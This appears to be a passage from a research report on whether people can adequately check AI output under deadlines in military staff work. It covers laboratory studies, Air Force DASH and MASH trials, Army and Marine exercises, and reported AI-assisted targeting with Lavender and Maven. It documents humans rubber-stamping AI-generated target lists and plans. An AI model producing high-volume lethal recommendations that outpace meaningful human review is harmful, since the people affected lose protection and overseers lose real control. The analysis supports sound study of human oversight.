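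Most of the people tested were still in training. A West Point graduate starts as a second lieutenant, while the officers who run planning and intelligence in a brigade or division usually have ten or more years of service. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with mid-career and late-career officers and with non-commissioned officers. More experience could make officers better or worse at catching bad advice. A senior intelligence officer knows what an enemy battalion normally does and may notice an implausible claim at once, but may also have seen a tool be right hundreds of times and stopped checking its output.

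Participants in these experiments judged an aircraft, a proposed strike or a short video, or supervised a simple plan. None of them had to check the kind of product a staff handles, such as a ten-page intelligence estimate. Such an estimate may contain a hundred claims, two of them wrong, and the officer must first decide which ones to check. A deadline may do much of its harm when the officer makes that choice.

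The participants also worked alone. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer may pass an AI summary to the planners, assuming they will question it, while the planners assume the intelligence section already has. An error in the summary would then get through even if each person were as careful as the West Point cadets. Orders from above can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they propose experiments with teams to test this.

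Such experiments are feasible with senior commanders. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, studied 29 of the Israeli Air Force's top commanders over 74 sessions of a training simulation in which the commanders allocated aircraft against an air attack. They varied the time pressure and the completeness of the information displayed. Researchers could add an AI adviser with a known set of errors to a similar simulation, then record which errors the commanders and their staffs caught as the time grew shorter.

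## Checking text written by language models against a deadline

A page of text from a language model is harder to check than a yes-or-no recommendation. One page of an intelligence summary may state where six enemy units are, how strong each is and when it last moved, and any of these statements can be wrong while the rest are right. An officer verifying the page has to check each claim against its source report.

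### Forty claims and eighteen minutes

Suppose a summary contains 40 claims, 2 of them wrong, and an officer needs 3 minutes to trace each one to its source. A full check takes two hours. With 18 minutes, the officer can trace 6 claims. If the officer picks them at random, the first error is among the 34 unchecked claims with probability 34/40, and the second is then among the other unchecked claims with probability 33/39. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

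1 − (34/40 × 33/39) = 0.28.

| Time available | Claims traced | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 min | 6 | 28% | 2% |
| 36 min | 12 | 52% | 8% |
| 60 min | 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 81 min | 27 | 90% | 45% |
| 120 min | 40 | 100% | 100% |

An officer who traces 6 of 40 claims and finds no errors has learned little. Such a check finds no errors 72 per cent of the time when 2 of the 40 claims are wrong, and still 15 per cent of the time when 10 are.

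A sensible officer would first check the claims that the commander's decision depends on, rather than choosing at random. If there are 10 of these and one is wrong, checking 6 gives a 60 per cent chance of catching the error. But the officer has to know which claims matter, and the wrong ones may not look suspicious. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes most errors in a set of machine-written summaries as subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, not wholesale inventions. Some summaries were largely accurate but had a wrong date or put events in the wrong order. A summary that gave the time of a battalion's river crossing as 0400 instead of 1400 would read just as well as a correct one.

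### What a summary leaves out

Tracing every claim to its source would still not reveal a report that the model ignored. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract information from medical papers and classified its 164 errors. In 83 cases, the model left out information that was in the source, and in 14 it invented data. It was not trained to read data from images, so newer models may miss less.

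*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. It also reports that when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, while in another comparison the software took about a minute to write one for a 15-minute appointment.

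A doctor can check the note against their memory of the appointment, but an intelligence officer who has not read the underlying reports has to go through them to see what the summary left out. If the summary draws on 60 reports and each takes 4 minutes to read, this takes four hours, which is the time the summary was meant to save. Planners who receive three tidy courses of action written by a model may also not notice that it left out a fourth.

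### Faster checks and missed errors

Reading a draft can use up the time saved by not writing it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that hospital clinicians who used a model's drafts spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. A staff with a fixed deadline might spend less time reading drafts to keep the time saved on writing.

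Software can speed up the check by showing the reader less. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or incorrect. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes produced an argument against a wrong one.

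The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the explanations made people much more likely to accept wrong answers. Irons and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how much. Let m be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Correctly accepted answers count towards both the acceptance rate and accuracy, so subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate leaves the wrong answers accepted minus the wrong answers rejected:

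acceptance − accuracy = 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m) = 0.6m − 0.3.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

At these speeds and miss rates, an officer with 18 minutes to check the 40-claim summary would get through 23 claims using the full sources and catch 0.85 of the 2 errors on average. With passages, the officer would get through 32 claims and catch 1.3 errors. With explanations, the officer would finish all 40 claims with a minute to spare and could report a complete check, but would catch only 0.8 errors, the fewest of the three methods.

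These figures come from members of the public who read popular articles with no deadline, so they are only a guide. The explanations did the most harm when the answer was a list or a summary, which is the kind of text a staff has to check. The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, although people trusted the explanations no more than the passages or the full article.

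Highlighting has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked language models' answers nearly 25 per cent faster when the facts behind each answer were highlighted, but the highlights also tended to make them believe the answer was correct.

*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) compared people who checked statements using full evidence with people who used a model's summary of it. The researchers simulated a deadline by combining individual judgements until both groups had used the same total time. Accuracy was almost equal, at about 0.31 on their scale. But no participant was working to that deadline, so the result does not show what people would skip in a hurry.

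### What people report about their own checking

*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) draws on interviews with participants in hackathons, where teams build software in a short time. They preferred to review AI output in small pieces, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. They also had trouble judging output in areas they did not understand, whatever the deadline. Participants had to fit checking in alongside building, fixing and presenting the product, much as headquarters staff must fit it in alongside writing the next order. The paper reports participants' recollections and does not count the errors they missed.

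Surveys are more reassuring, although someone who glances at one link can honestly say they checked. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified AI output, 51 per cent said they verified it selectively and 11 per cent said they never did. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey of knowledge workers who said lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

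Logs of what people do are more informative. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a model that researchers had set up to give plausible false information. Those who over-relied on it often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the first step, understanding the task. Some hesitated over false information but still accepted it.

### Ten minutes or thirty to write a recommendation

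In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied the deadline for a task that resembles staff work. Their 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the council dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer, and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that differed in relevance, reliability and point of view.

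Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Pilot participants without a limit had taken about 20. Depending on the condition, participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, loaded with all seven documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's reliability. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument.

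| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Gain from extra time | Documents recalled, 30 min (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, and with 30 minutes they wrote the worst. The overall reversal is statistically significant (F(3,381) = 6.39, p < 0.001) and accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared).

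The comparisons between individual groups are weaker. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start wrote essays that scored significantly higher than those of the group that got it late, but not significantly higher than those of the group without it. With 30 minutes, no two groups' scores differed significantly. Scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, judging by the reported standard errors. Compared with no access, early access therefore raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations with 10 minutes and lowered them by about 0.43 with 30 minutes.

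With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main ideas of significantly fewer documents than those who never had it. People with early access also recalled fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with constant access correctly judged the reliability of only 34 per cent of the documents, compared with 44 per cent for people without the chatbot. With 10 minutes, every group recalled the main ideas of only about 2 of the 7 documents.

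Zhi and colleagues think that people who started with the chatbot became anchored to their first ideas. Most had used it to summarise or clarify the documents rather than to make the decision, but even this seems to have steered their later thinking. The logs support this account. The extra 20 minutes added about two arguments that had not come from the chatbot among people who worked alone first or throughout, but fewer than 0.3 among people with access from the start. While writing, people with constant access opened 2.42 documents on average, compared with 3.63 for people without the chatbot.

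The most useful comparison is between early and late access, because in the 30-minute condition both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, so only the order differed. Researchers have varied the order of advice in a similar way in simple choice tasks. Late access also made people's essays significantly less one-sided than those of people without the chatbot, with about as many arguments. Eight participants who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments for it once the chatbot became available.

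Besides anchoring, low motivation could explain why participants added few new arguments and reopened few documents. They received a flat payment and could not finish early, so those who had a decent essay after 10 minutes may have stopped trying. In a headquarters, either cause could leave an early AI draft largely unchanged, however much time the staff had to improve it.

### From the council to the headquarters

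An intelligence section also has to turn conflicting documents of uneven reliability into a recommendation by a deadline. The result on source reliability probably matters most for checking the model's text. An officer who has read only the model's account of a report may not remember that the report came from a doubtful source, and would then be slower to question it when a better one arrives.

The time limits do not carry over directly to military staffs. Ten minutes was half the time people took without a limit, and 30 minutes was one and a half times as long as they took. A brigade with eight hours to plan could have less time than it needs or more, depending on how difficult the mission is. If the result holds for staffs, starting from an AI summary may help a staff that is short of time, but it may lead to a narrower estimate if the staff does it out of habit when it has time to read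 the reports first.

The participants were recruited online and knew nothing about the case, while an intelligence officer already has expectations about the enemy. The participants also wrote their own essays, whereas a staff officer may receive a finished draft.

The experiment also did not test whether people catch wrong advice. In their own trials, Zhi and colleagues never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so hurried participants could generally borrow from it safely. The scoring treats errors differently than a staff would. An essay with five valid arguments and one invented fact scores 4, which is above the average of every 10-minute group. If the invented fact is the location of an enemy minefield, it could endanger troops even though the five arguments are valid.

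Participants were not aware of most of these effects. Their ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, even though their essays did. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report how carefully they check.

### Slower answers seem more thoughtful

People also judge a model's text by how long it takes to appear. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use an assistant for writing and advice tasks. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, but the assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

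Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. An officer who makes the same assumption might check a slow answer less carefully, even if the delay came from a congested satellite link. Tan and colleagues did not test this, because they did not measure whether people caught errors. Trust ratings did not differ between the delays, nor did the rate at which people copied the assistant's text. Only five people mentioned using the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

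## Planning exercises: what was timed and how much review time was left

Exercises are closer to a working headquarters than laboratory experiments are, because trained personnel use AI tools on realistic military problems. The most detailed figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. The Air Force has published how quickly software produced plans and some information about their quality, but not how long people spent checking them.

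### How the DASH trials worked

The Air Force held three two-week trials in Las Vegas in 2025. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. They often have only minutes for each problem, much less time than a brigade staff has to write an order.

According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with the tools they use at their home stations, while software developers watched. The developers then wrote AI tools for one step of the battle managers' work and revised them after test runs. The squadron that hosted the trial analysed the results, so almost all the published figures come from the organisers.

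In DASH-1 in April 2025, the tools had to suggest what to do about something that appeared on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official press release, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the trials. He said that crews with the tools decided in a seventh of the time on average. He also said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

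The first of these figures covers people and software together, so any checking had to fit into a seventh of the time that people alone had needed for the whole decision. If a decision used to take seven minutes, a crew would have had one minute to read the software's suggestions, check them and choose. Some of the time saved may come from practice, since the crews had already worked through a similar scenario without the tools.

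Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's view that the software produced more solutions without a fall in quality. But if it produced three times as many valid solutions as people did at the same error rate, it also produced three times as many faulty ones, and the crews had less time to find them.

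### Ten plans in eight seconds

The task in DASH-2, in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapons and aircraft for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan, taking less than a second where people took more than five minutes.

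Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Every statement in such a plan can be true, so the officer has to think of the weather unprompted, just as the reader of an AI summary has to think of the report it left out. DefenseScoop adds that the software gave some wrong answers because the Air Force had not given it weather data, which a person would have considered automatically.

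Other published figures for DASH-2 do not match Claude's. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over as head of the team, says the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Going from Claude's 16 minutes to eight seconds would be 120 times faster. One of the battle managers put the time without AI at about 10 minutes. The officials may have been describing different tools or counting from different starting points.

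Ohlund also said two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but gives no figure for people. Its only validity figure is for one company's tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Officials said a single correction to the tool's algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

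If they were right, at least two thirds of that tool's faults had the same cause. This could make checking easier, because an officer who spotted the pattern could reject the affected plans at a glance. But faults may also come in groups. On a cloudy day, a tool that ignores cloud might put infrared weapons in most of its ten plans, leaving the officer few sound alternatives.

### Who judged the plans in DASH-3

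In DASH-3, in September 2025, the tools had to produce fuller plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

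The Air Force itself judged whether the plans were valid, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force has not named the judges, published their criteria or disclosed whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who expected the software to do well could have favored it in doubtful cases.

The comparison also sets the best tool from seven teams against people in general. The Air Force gave no validity figures for the other tools. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the developers of the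 best tool had first converted all the text and spreadsheets into a form the tool could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 97 per cent may not cover the kind of fault Claude described in DASH-2. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully model the weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool can respond correctly to that announcement and still overlook cloud over a target.

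The 48 per cent is the more worrying figure for anyone who relies on human review, because it suggests that the reviewers would be people who produced valid plans less than half the time on problems like these. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, and they would do better on familiar problems. But an airman who doesn't know how jamming works will struggle to find the fault in a jamming plan, even with plenty of time.

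The Air Force has not published the share of plans that were valid after people had reviewed the software's output and made their choice. Review could have raised the 97 per cent by removing faulty plans, or lowered it if people discarded good plans or edited them badly. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", a good foundation but not perfect. She started out sceptical and came to trust the tools more. The organisers would have had to record which faulty plans participants accepted as the exercise went on to tell whether their growing trust made them less careful.

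### How much time each plan gets

Based on Claude's figures for DASH-2, officers who keep the 16 minutes that the old method took would have an estimated 952 seconds to review the ten plans after the software has run, or about 95 seconds per plan. If their commander shortens the deadline to five minutes, they would have about 29 seconds per plan.

| Time allowed for the problem | Time per plan, checking all ten | Time per plan, checking only three |
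|---|---|---|
| 16 min | 95 s | 5 min 17 s |
| 5 min | 29 s | 1 min 37 s |
| 3 min | 17 s | 57 s |

The three-minute row corresponds to one officer working through the 20 problems of the one-hour DASH-2 run one at a time. To catch the infrared fault, an officer would have to know how the weapon finds its target, look up the weather there at the time of the strike and compare the two. That could easily take 29 seconds, which would leave no time to check fuel, range or the risk to civilians. If 70 per cent of the plans are valid, three of the ten are unsound on average.

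An officer who needs only one workable plan can check the ten in order and stop at the first sound one. If each plan has an independent 70 per cent chance of being sound, the officer checks 1/0.7, or about 1.4, plans on average. That leaves about 11 minutes per plan within the old 16 minutes, and about three and a half within five minutes. Stopping early means not comparing several options, which is one of the main reasons for generating ten, and it works less well when the plans share a fault. Review time per plan therefore depends on how many options a commander wants to see, as well as on the deadline.

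The same reasoning gives a general limit. If N items arrive each hour and R reviewers divide them up, the reviewers can spend on average at most

60 × R / N minutes per item.

If two reviewers split 30 items an hour, they have 4 minutes for each item. That drops to 2 minutes if both have to check every item, and to 1 minute if they also spend half of each hour on other work. A staff that falls behind has to let items queue, add reviewers, produce fewer items or check each one for less time.

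Reviewing 6,000 solutions an hour at one minute each would take 100 people. The DASH-2 tools ranked their solutions so that people didn't have to review them all. A person who looks at only the top ten of 300 leaves the software to reject the other 290. If the ranking doesn't account for the weather, the best plan for a cloudy day may be too far down the list for anyone to see.

### Fewer faults, but harder to catch

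More accurate software lets fewer faults reach the reviewer, but the reviewer may then become less likely to notice each one. The first effect is simple arithmetic. Take an invented officer who catches 80 per cent of unsound plans and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. For every 100 plans, the results are:

| Valid plans | Unsound plans | Unsound plans caught | Unsound plans missed | Sound plans wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
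|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 77% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |
| 97% | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 20% |

The officer is equally careful in every row, but with the best software, four out of five rejections are mistakes. Colleagues under a deadline will soon notice that most objections waste time, and the officer may start approving doubtful plans.

A more reliable tool also makes faults too rare to keep the officer alert. If faults are independent, an officer who reviews 30 plans from the 97 per cent tool has a 40 per cent chance of seeing no unsound plans. With the 70 per cent tool, that would almost never happen. Strickland and colleagues' air traffic experiment is consistent with this, since wrong advice did more harm when it came from the more reliable aid.

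The more the software improves, the more alertness an officer can lose before it does more harm than the old version. If a tool improves from 70 to 90 per cent, roughly the correction that officials described in DASH-2, more faults would get through only if the officer's catch rate fell from 80 per cent to below 40. With the 97 per cent tool, only 3 faults per 100 plans would get through even if the officer caught none, half as many as with the 70 per cent tool and an officer who catches 80 per cent.

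In this example, better software is usually worth having even if people check it less. But the calculation counts every fault equally, and the faults that remain may be the hardest for people to see, because developers are likely to fix the common and obvious ones first. Also, if a staff carries out ten times as many plans because the software is better, 97 per cent validity produces as many unsound plans as 70 per cent did before.

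### Later trials link several tools

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, which linked three AI tools in sequence. The first identified possible targets and other objects of interest, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third produced courses of action. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), different companies built the three tools used in each run.

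Linking the tools makes their output harder to check. If each of the three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, that falls to 73 per cent. A later tool might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also build a sensible-looking plan around the wrong target. An officer who sees only the finished plan would have to trace the mistake back through software from three companies.

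Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in the trial, told the Air Force that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking the week before. With the tools, they completed five or six in the same time. That is roughly 8 to 12 minutes per tasking, including any checking. The team used the time saved to complete more taskings. If they had kept to one an hour, they could have spent most of the hour on review. Sochia described the options as accurate, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed, and the Air Force has published no validity figures.

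Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the organisers asked participants to act as "expert evaluators" and look for weaknesses in the software's logic. The developers sat directly behind them. People told to find faults probably check more closely than people who have to finish their taskings, so even a detailed record of this trial might overstate how well crews would check the same tools in a war.

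The Air Force reported on another DASH trial in September 2026. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) says that this time software showed participants measurements of how each run was going, both with and without the companies' tools. The rules of engagement also changed in some scenarios while the crews were working. Such changes could be used to test whether people notice that a recommended strike no longer complies with the rules. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the data supported the view that good tools free up operators' mental resources. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions workload data from the trial, but the Air Force published neither the workload data nor the measurements shown to participants.

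### Army and Marine Corps exercises

Army brigades have used AI on orders that take most of a day to write, which is closer to ordinary staff work. The staff that produced three orders in about 23 hours each told the Modern War Institute that AI helped most with tasks that were mostly clerical and needed little judgement. Its section chiefs caught some errors, so review worked at least some of the time, but without a separate search of the final orders, nobody knows how many they missed.

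Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade was more cautious in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Each staff section had its own chatbot, based on language models trained on military doctrine, but the brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action, so it had no AI-made plans to review. Bell told Breaking Defense that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that the work needs a skilled staff. The DASH-3 results do not necessarily contradict him, because companies built those tools specifically for air planning, and the tools accounted for routes and distances.

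Students in planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College knew that language models make things up, but they still used the model more for subjects outside their own expertise, according to War on the Rocks. One example was an Army artillery officer assigned to a different role. Students were least able to spot errors in these subjects, and under a deadline the specialist who could check the output may be busy.

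The Army's Command and General Staff College held a wargame with AI in November 2025. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, AI increased the amount of work the participants completed. A photograph in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows students meeting to discuss and validate the enemy reactions the AI had produced. The students therefore spent some time on review, but the photograph does not show how long they took or what they rejected.

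The same Small Wars Journal article shows how claims about speed can change as people repeat them. It credits the DASH trials with cutting the time needed to judge wargame results from hours to minutes, but the Air Force's own figures are for producing recommendations and plans, where the time fell from minutes to seconds.

In another exercise at the college, AI played the higher headquarters while 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division for two weeks. Small Wars Journal recommends the method as a way for units to train at their own pace. A staff expects to question a draft from its own software, but it normally carries out orders from above. If headquarters at several levels start using AI to write real orders, a staff may need to check documents that it now accepts on authority.

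Harrell and Pitts still provide the clearest reports of tempo reducing review. They described exercises in which staffs skipped wargames or ran them perfunctorily, though AI was not the cause.

### What the exercises recorded

Neither the published results from the Air Force trials nor the evidence from the Army and Marine Corps exercises measures rubber-stamping. The Air Force may already have some of the data needed to measure it. Its human performance researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, according to the Department of War, but the published results cover only speed, quantity and validity.

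The grades below apply to each exercise's main claim. "Measured" means the organisers collected data, "observed" means someone present described what people did, and "anecdotal" means participants gave their own account afterwards.

| Exercise | Main claim | Grade | Evidence on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, DASH-2 and DASH-3 | Faster recommendations, with errors similar to people's or fewer | Measured by the organisers | No review times, rejection rates or planted errors published |
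| MASH | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Anecdotal | Participants had instructions to look for faults; no figures published |
| DASH trial reported in September 2026 | Tools free up mental resources | Measured, but data unpublished | No review times, rejection rates or planted errors published |
| Army brigade, three orders | About 23 hours per order | Anecdotal | Types of error caught, but no count of errors caught or missed |
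| Bell's brigade | Language models unsuitable for courses of action | Anecdotal | Staff kept AI out of this step |
| Army staff college wargame | More work completed | Observed | Students met to validate output |
| Marine Corps staff college | More use outside students' own expertise | Observed | Use was higher where checking is harder |

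## High-tempo targeting in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders rely mostly on unnamed participants and official statements for information about wartime targeting, whereas the exercises had observers and, in some cases, researchers collecting data. The two best-known wartime cases are Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza and the American use of the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

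### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender became widely known in April 2024 through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published jointly with its sister publication, Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the Gaza offensive. According to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024), all six had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Guardian drew on the same six officers, so its report does not independently confirm their accounts. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify what they said.

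The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many characteristics from its dataset they matched. That dataset included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list of these targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point.

Ynetnews reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and concluded that 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

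According to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had marked someone. One source spent about 20 seconds checking each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Another, identified as B., said verification took "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

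This check could stop a strike on a woman whom the system had wrongly marked, but not on a wrongly marked man, such as a civil defence worker. Taking 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would have helped only if the officer had used the time to look at other evidence. If the raw intelligence was available, as the officers' account implies, approving a wrong name was over-reliance on the system, but the army's rules allowed it.

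Lack of time may not explain why the check on each target was so short. One officer told the Guardian, in remarks reposted by Ednews, of spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". At that speed, 60 targets take 20 minutes. An officer with two hours a day for checking could have spent 2 minutes on each, so either other duties must have filled the day or nobody expected a longer check.

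The officers also gave other reasons. One described constant pressure from above to supply more targets. The list was also so long, and most people on it so unimportant, that checking each one carefully did not seem worth the time. Another officer said they trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. In terms of the earlier model of checking time, these officers had a low estimate of the harm a mistake would do, as well as placing a high value on each minute.

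Interest in producing targets faster predates the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine reported that a 2021 book, published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", called for a machine that could rapidly process data and generate thousands of potential targets. The magazine identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit.

### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected collateral damage.

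UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the software in similar terms, saying that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. The fuller version of the story on Space War questions his distinction between a database and a target list, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target and a database of supposed Hamas members would therefore in effect be a list of potential targets.

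The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender identified suspects and whether officers had to check the intelligence behind each name. They do not directly contradict each other on how long the check took. The IDF gave no review times in its reply, and officers could spend 20 seconds on a check even if a directive required an independent examination.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. In a later experiment, Israeli personnel trusted human sources more than AI, but this does not settle the matter because the published accounts mention no comparable demand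 for targets.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

Palantir, an American software company, makes the Maven Smart System, which V Corps used in its exercise. The Pentagon has rapidly made Maven central to the US military, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. According to Summers's *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude in the Iran war and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Several people familiar with US operations also told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

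The firmest evidence concerns another model, xAI's chatbot Grok. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. The officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The declaration places a language model in the process that led to strikes, but does not show what the model contributed to any one of them.

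Published figures for the pace of the campaign cover different periods and forces. They include a count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and the attackers' own claims. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding rules on military AI, repeats the attackers' claims.

| Claim | Whose strikes | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
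| More than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours | US | More than 1,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | US | 500 | Just Security |
| 4,000 targets in the first four days | US and Israel | 1,000 | Hehir |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | US and Israel | 425 | Just Security, citing Airwars |

None of these figures measures the time spent on review. The first-day total was reportedly ten times what the US military could process before Maven, but the published accounts do not include the number of reviewers or how much of the work they did before the war began. Just Security also cautions that nobody can say definitively that AI made the pace possible.

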